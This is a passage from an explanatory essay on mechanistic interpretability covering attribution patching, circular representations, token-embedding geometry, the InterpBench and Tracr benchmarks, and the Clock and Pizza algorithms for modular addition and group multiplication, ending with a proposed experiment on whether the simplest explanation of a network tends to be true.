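On a plateau the slope is close to zero, so attribution patching would wrongly predict almost no effect for a patch that crosses the boundary. This is the same problem as in the sigmoid example, but for the whole network instead of one unit. But most patches change a single component, which is a smaller step, and many studies use pairs of prompts that differ by only one name. In Zhang and Wang's tests, swapping names gave errors of 15 to 22 per cent. Replacing a word with a random token gave errors of 42 to 69 per cent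 on factual recall and 7 to 44 per cent on a task about comparing numbers. The tasks also differed, so this is only weak evidence that estimates are better when the prompts are similar.

Plateaus are probably not the only reason for bad estimates. Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Yet when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models, Gemma 2 2B had the second-lowest correlation for the residual stream.

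We also don't know how far the finding applies to current models, because the main experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. The trend with size suggests that much larger models have even sharper boundaries, but the Gemma results show that we can't assume this.

Plateaus could also help to test whether sparse autoencoders find a network's own units. If real activations are sums of dictionary entries, adding up suitable entries should produce an activation that the network responds to as it would to a real one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and found that their artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. Either the dictionary is missing something or the entries combine in ways the researchers did not reproduce.

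### Months on a circle

All these experiments moved activations in straight lines or in arbitrary directions. If the activations for related inputs lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through activations the model may never produce. If the output changes suddenly along that line, this doesn't show that it would change suddenly along the curve.

In the best-known examples, reported by Engels and colleagues in 2024, several language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. A circle suits tasks such as finding the day two days after Sunday, because moving round it leads back to the start. When the researchers changed the part of the activations that lies in the plane of the circle, the models' answers to such questions changed, so the circles help produce those answers.

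Representations of numbers that don't repeat in a cycle can also lie on a curve. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its activations for successive counts follow a curve that bends through several dimensions. Character counts can take many more values than the seven days of the week, so they show the curve's shape in more detail.

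### Along the curve or across it

A smooth curve through the activations proves little by itself, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions we can draw one through any twelve points in any order. If we drew one through the months in alphabetical order and moved along it, the model would presumably output the months in that order, because the curve passes through the real activations for each month. We need to test whether the points between the months also have meaningful effects on the model's output.

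A better test compares a path along the curve with the straight chord between the same two points. Suppose the twelve months are 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, and the model scores each month by projecting the activations onto that month's direction. January and July are opposite each other. Along the curve between them, the highest-scoring month changes from January to February, March and so on, reaching April at the halfway point. The chord instead passes through the centre of the circle, where every month scores zero. A quarter of the way along it, January scores 0.5 and February 0.43. January has the highest score until the centre, and July has the highest score after it.

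We would learn little from comparing the arc with the chord unless the two points are far apart. Between March and April, the middle of the chord is at 97 per cent of the circle's radius, so the two paths are nearly the same. The result also depends on how the model uses the circle. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the middle of the chord between them is at only 22 per cent of the radius, but the direction from the centre still passes through Tuesday and then Wednesday along the way. A model that used only this direction would give the days in the right order on both paths, so orderly outputs along the chord would be no evidence against the circle.

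Researchers can make the test harder to pass by leaving out some inputs when they fit the circle. For example, they could fit it without any activations for March, then set the activations to the point midway between February and April. If the model behaves as if the month were March, the circle has correctly predicted the meaning of a point that wasn't used to fit it. The alphabetical curve would almost certainly fail this test.

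### Are token embeddings smooth?

The first layer also provides evidence against smooth shapes. There, a language model looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these embeddings lie on a smooth shape, or manifold.

Their null hypothesis is that the neighbourhood of each token is smooth and fairly flat. To test it, they count how many other tokens lie within a distance r of the token as r grows. On a shape with d dimensions, the count grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance then gives a straight line with a slope of d. A significant change of slope at short distances is evidence against a manifold.

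They also tested a broader family of shapes, called fibre bundles, in which the number of dimensions may fall as the distance grows. A rope, for example, extends in three dimensions over a millimetre, but over a metre only its length matters. A significant rise in the slope is evidence against these shapes too, and the researchers tested for one separately at smaller and larger distances.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle (smaller, larger distances) |
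|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

In each model, the test rejects a manifold for only 0.10 to 0.14 per cent of the tokens. But a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one clear exception refutes the claim that all the embeddings lie on one. The test also can't show that the other 99.9 per cent have smooth neighbourhoods.

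Robinson and colleagues used a significance level of 1 in 1,000. If they applied it to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral 7B, not far from the numbers in the table. They say that their reported p-values account for the many tests. If the correction also covers the counts, dozens of tokens in each model really are irregular. If it doesn't, many of the rejections could be due to chance, though the strongest result in each model is too extreme for that, with p-values ranging from about 5 in a billion to 3 in 10 million.

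Robinson and colleagues warn that rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show what structure exists instead. A token might sit at a sharp point or a pinch, where no smooth surface is possible, or on a smooth surface that bends too tightly for the test to detect. Because the vocabulary is a finite set of points, some smooth surface passes through all of them. The manifold hypothesis therefore rules something out only if we limit how sharply the surface may bend. The researchers chose that limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

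They suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities, since "affect" and "monitor" are among the tokens for which the test rejects a fibre bundle. They also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the output for almost all possible transformers, though a trained transformer might be one of the exceptions. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers. This is easy to test by giving a model pairs of prompts that mean the same but differ in whether they contain an irregular token, but they leave such experiments to future work.

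### Smooth curves from irregular tokens

Irregular embeddings are compatible with smooth curves in later layers, because the two findings concern different sets of points. Robinson and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary, using distances in all the dimensions of the embedding, whereas a circle of weekdays involves seven words and one plane. The weekdays can form a neat circle in that plane even if they are scattered in the other dimensions and most other tokens follow no pattern.

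Later layers also compute things that no single embedding contains. In the line-breaking task, the position on the curve depends on the total length of all the tokens since the last line break. The model could record the lengths of individual tokens very irregularly and still add them up and place the total on a smooth curve. A smooth curve for the character count also doesn't show whether the model's activations as a whole form a smooth shape. An experiment can refute a claim of smoothness only if the claim specifies the layer, inputs and directions it covers, and how tightly the shape may bend.

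## Is the simpler explanation the true one where the mechanism is known?

To find out how often the simplest faithful explanation is the true one, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. Some write or train a network to carry out an algorithm they have chosen. Others train small networks on arithmetic, where they can test the network on every input and mathematicians know the possible methods well.

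### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language designed to resemble what a transformer can do. Instructions that change the value at each position separately become MLP blocks, and instructions that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

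At each position in a text, one program calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the running share. The compiler reserves separate dimensions for each variable throughout the network, so the location of each variable is known.

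Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like these compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and that it has no superposition. It therefore satisfies, by construction, the assumptions of a method that expects sparse circuits and units with one meaning. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks less tidy by training a linear map to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

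### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to use a known circuit. InterpBench has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled network, and for the other it is a simplified version of a published circuit for choosing between two names. Training rewards a network for three things:

- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
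- When the researchers swap an activation inside the circuit, its output changes as the algorithm predicts.
- When they swap an activation outside the circuit, its answer stays the same.

The researchers trained the 16 main networks until they passed every swap of both kinds on a separate set of examples. An earlier method left out the third requirement. Its networks also matched the algorithm on every swap inside the circuit, but components outside the circuit still affected their answers. An explanation can therefore have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy and still leave out part of the mechanism.

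These networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks do, in the spread of their weights and in how their accuracy falls when ACDC removes components. But their mechanism is a little less certain. Replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its average has no effect, as expected, but setting it to zero sometimes does. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

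The researchers tested five search methods on the 16 main networks and scored each on how well it ranked the circuit's true edges above the others. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which trains an on/off switch for each component. Attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the slopes in these networks were very small. A version of it that averages slopes along a path, as integrated gradients does, did not differ significantly from ACDC. ACDC and subnetwork probing both favour small circuits, so a preference for simplicity can't explain the gap between them. They also differ in how they evaluate edges and components, since ACDC tests each edge with a real intervention and subnetwork probing relies on slopes.

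InterpBench can test whether a method finds a circuit, but not whether simple circuits are common in ordinarily trained networks, because the researchers chose the algorithms and nearly all are short programs. Suppose someone builds 100 networks for a task and gives 90 of them a short algorithm and 10 a long one. Always choosing the shortest algorithm as the explanation would be right 90 per cent of the time, whatever ordinary training would have produced.

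Later benchmarks have the same limitation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench to train a system that locates circuits in networks it has not seen, with 25 cases for development and 16 held back. It says no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention another benchmark, MIB, which includes ordinary language models as well as synthetic ones, and cite concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

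### Addition on a clock face

Small networks trained in the ordinary way avoid this problem because their mechanism comes from training. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the method works like this:

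1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. The cosine of the sum is cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b, which is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1 on the clock.
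3. The score of each possible answer c is the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for 2 and −1 for 7.

If the network placed all 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, on which moving from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

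Scores calculated from this method account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's own scores. Interventions also support the claim that the network uses this method. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the output except the five key frequencies, the network's average error fell by 70 per cent. The network did worse than guessing when they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies out of the MLP block.

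In the same network, training also replaced one mechanism with another. The network had memorised the training pairs by about 1,400 passes through the data, but did well on other pairs only after about 10,000. In between, the angle method gradually took over while the answers on the training pairs stayed right, so for thousands of passes a full explanation had to include both memorisation and adding angles. Weight decay removed the memorised part, and without weight decay or a similar penalty the network did not learn to generalise. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers explained this as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency under weight decay, and used the explanation to predict new effects that they then observed. This is some evidence that training can favour an efficient mechanism as well as a simple function, at least when it penalises large weights.

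### Midpoints instead of angles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm. They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles, but the Pizza then takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added.

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. For 6 and 7, which also sum to 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees, and doubling gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The algorithm is named after their slices on either side of the centre.

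The scores reveal which method a network uses. The Clock gives an answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Pizza gives

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the Pizza assigns higher confidence to its answer for the first sum. The Pizza fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

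Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had constant attention, which always gave both numbers equal weight, and the other had ordinary attention. Both answered every sum correctly.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the slopes for the two numbers | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation in the right answer's score that the gap between the numbers doesn't explain (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
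| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two points, so moving either point has the same effect and the slopes should match. The slopes do match in the network with constant attention. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

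The Clock has the shorter formula and is more familiar, so someone choosing the simplest explanation would probably have picked it for both networks. Both explanations predict every answer, so checking output accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two explanations by examining slopes and scores and by removing circles.

The Pizza may still be simpler for a network to compute. The Clock has to multiply numbers, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, and two neurons can compute |z| as max(0, z) + max(0, −z). Absolute values can approximately double an angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The Clock has the shorter formula, but the Pizza uses operations the architecture computes easily, so which is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured.

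### Which design choices select the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions to find out when each algorithm appears. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when their attention was mostly constant and the Clock when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Their explanation is that attention can do the multiplication the Clock needs, while extra width mainly helps the linear layers, which suit the Pizza. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

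Most networks fit neither description well. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers closely enough in circles to count as circular. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks' algorithms to future work.

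These figures come closer than any benchmark to measuring how often a simple explanation is right. The explanation "it adds angles on circles" predicts every answer of every successful one-layer network, but by this standard it can be the mechanism of at most 34 per cent of them. The researchers gave every proportion of ordinary attention equal weight and set a strict cut-off for circles, so a different weighting or a looser cut-off would change that share.

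### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of network share one algorithm and that the Clock does not arise in practice. They examined what the neurons receive before applying max(0, z). The neurons tuned to one circle should receive points on a ring if the network has already added the angles, or midpoints, which fill a disc, if it has averaged the two numbers.

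In one of Zhong's own Clock networks, the inputs to the neurons formed a disc, much as in a Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained Clock and Pizza networks, most neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were nearly equal, where the midpoints are farthest from the centre. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together behaved differently, so the method can detect differences between networks.

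But an appendix to the same paper reports a "very strong difference" between the two kinds of network in how well the slopes for the two numbers match. The researchers found that ordinary attention is a weak source of multiplication, and that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a signal that already depends on the sum. The evidence best supports the view that both kinds of network share a first step but differ in how much attention contributes. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes.

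The evidence from Nanda and colleagues does not settle whether their network uses the Clock or the Pizza method. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 81 per cent of the variation in its scores. The 95 per cent they report is therefore weaker evidence for the Clock than it would be if a Pizza network scored near zero on the same test. Extra circles could also close the gap between 81 and 95 per cent by strengthening a Pizza network's weak answers. The ablations in the output would not distinguish the two methods either, because both end with the same sines and cosines of a + b.

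*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers both. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us work out a sum from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, which is the answer modulo 12. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so on this account each neuron picks out a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network combines several such sets to find the answer.

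A single explanation for all networks is shorter than a separate one for each, but it rules out less. It is consistent with both the Clock and the Pizza, so we can't use it to determine which one a network uses. It can still be tested, because it predicts that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. If 5 circles were enough for a modulus of 100, about 10 should be enough for 10,000. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles does grow logarithmically.

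The explanation of Pizza networks also has a gap at the step where the network doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by running the MLP block on every possible input. That test shows what the block computes but not how. An explanation can therefore be correct about the algorithm and still rely on a table of answers for one of its steps.

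### Shuffling five cards

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives another operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called S₅. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other. The result usually depends on which shuffle comes first, whereas order doesn't matter in addition.

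In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks using representations. A representation assigns each operation a matrix, or table of numbers, so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations. For a shuffle, the matrix can be 5 by 5, with a 1 in row j and column i if the shuffle moves the card in place i to place j, and 0s elsewhere.

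On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles, applies the inverse of each possible answer, and adds up the diagonal. With our 5 by 5 matrices, this total is the number of cards back where they started. The right answer returns all five cards, while an answer that is wrong by one swap returns only three. The networks use representations that can't be split into smaller ones, which here lowers every total by 1. For a rotation, the total is twice the cosine of the angle, so the Clock is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues supported their account by examining the weights and removing parts of the network. They found that networks consistently used this family of methods, but that which representations a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

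In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that leave the fifth card in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size, in this case five sets of 24 shuffles, one for each place where the fifth card can end up.

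A network can use cosets to narrow down the answer without multiplying whole matrices. If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, the answer must be one of the 24 shuffles that move the fifth card to place 4. Tracking a second card leaves 6 candidates, a third leaves 2, and a fourth leaves 1. This example is simplified, since the networks may combine several kinds of coset. But Stander and colleagues conclude that the networks break the group into cosets and use them to solve the task perfectly.

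The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can describe the same numbers. In the 5 by 5 matrix for a shuffle, the last column has a 1 in row 4 exactly when the shuffle moves the fifth card to place 4. That entry is both part of a representation and a record of which coset the shuffle belongs to. Finding numbers from this matrix in a network's activations therefore can't show whether the network multiplies matrices or tracks cosets. Stander and colleagues draw the general lesson that more than one theory can fit the observations, even though they could test every possible input and knew the mathematics of the task well.

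### What moved the dispute forward

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. They combined the two into a more complete explanation, then used it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The proofs supported the new explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which they could not prove a useful bound turned out to work differently.

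A proof can also fail because of small errors in a correct explanation, but here the explanation was often wrong about the network. A single explanation for every network would have been simpler but false.

Simplicity did little to decide between the matrix and coset accounts. Nobody rejected either one for being longer than the other. Researchers made progress by finding structure that neither account covered and by testing the new explanation on many networks. Length did matter in the proofs, where an explanation has to save work.

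Mathematical analysis of training provides another kind of evidence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron in a two-layer network almost always settles on a single representation that can't be split. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies longer sequences of operations and finds that networks acquire such features one after another, in order of importance. These results give a reason to expect representations even for someone with no preference for neat explanations. They don't fully settle the dispute about cosets, because a neuron built from a representation can also record a coset.

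### Counting how often the simplest explanation is right

None of these studies counted how often the simplest faithful explanation was the true one across many networks with known mechanisms. The benchmarks measure how well search methods recover edges, and the arithmetic studies compare a few rival explanations. A count would need to include cases where the true mechanism is long and cases where a false explanation passes the same tests as the true one.

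One version could use the training method behind InterpBench:

1. Choose tasks that a network can solve by at least two algorithms of clearly different lengths. The shapes task is one, since a network could make three comparisons or look up all 81 answers.
2. For each task, train some networks to use the short algorithm and an equal number to use the long one.
3. Give the networks to researchers who don't know which is which. They list every explanation that passes a fixed set of interventions.
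4. Measure the length of each explanation in two or more languages chosen in advance.
5. Set aside the networks for which only one explanation passes, and count how often the shortest is right among the rest.

This experiment can show whether the search itself is biased, but not what ordinary training prefers, because the short and long algorithms are equally common. If researchers often report the short algorithm when the network uses the long one, their interventions are too weak, and their preference for simplicity keeps them from noticing.

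To learn about ordinary training, researchers would have to let training determine the mechanism, then identify it with a separate test that doesn't use length. Modular addition is a good place to start because they can train thousands of networks with little compute and test every input. They would need to fix the mix of architectures in advance and include networks that don't arrange the numbers in circles. They would also have to agree on what counts as a different mechanism, which is difficult, as the argument over the Clock and Pizza algorithms shows.

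The experiment can be fairly small. Suppose two explanations pass the tests for each network, so choosing at random is right half the time. If the shorter one is right 60 per cent of the time, about 200 networks are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from chance.

The stronger claim, that each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, is easier to refute. It predicts that when two explanations of a network differ by ten bits, the longer one is right only once in 1,025 cases. If that were true, the longer explanation would be right in three or more of 200 such networks only about once in 1,000 repetitions of the experiment. A smaller preference for short explanations could still be consistent with that result, and comparing pairs that differ by one, five and ten bits in the same data could give an estimate of its size.
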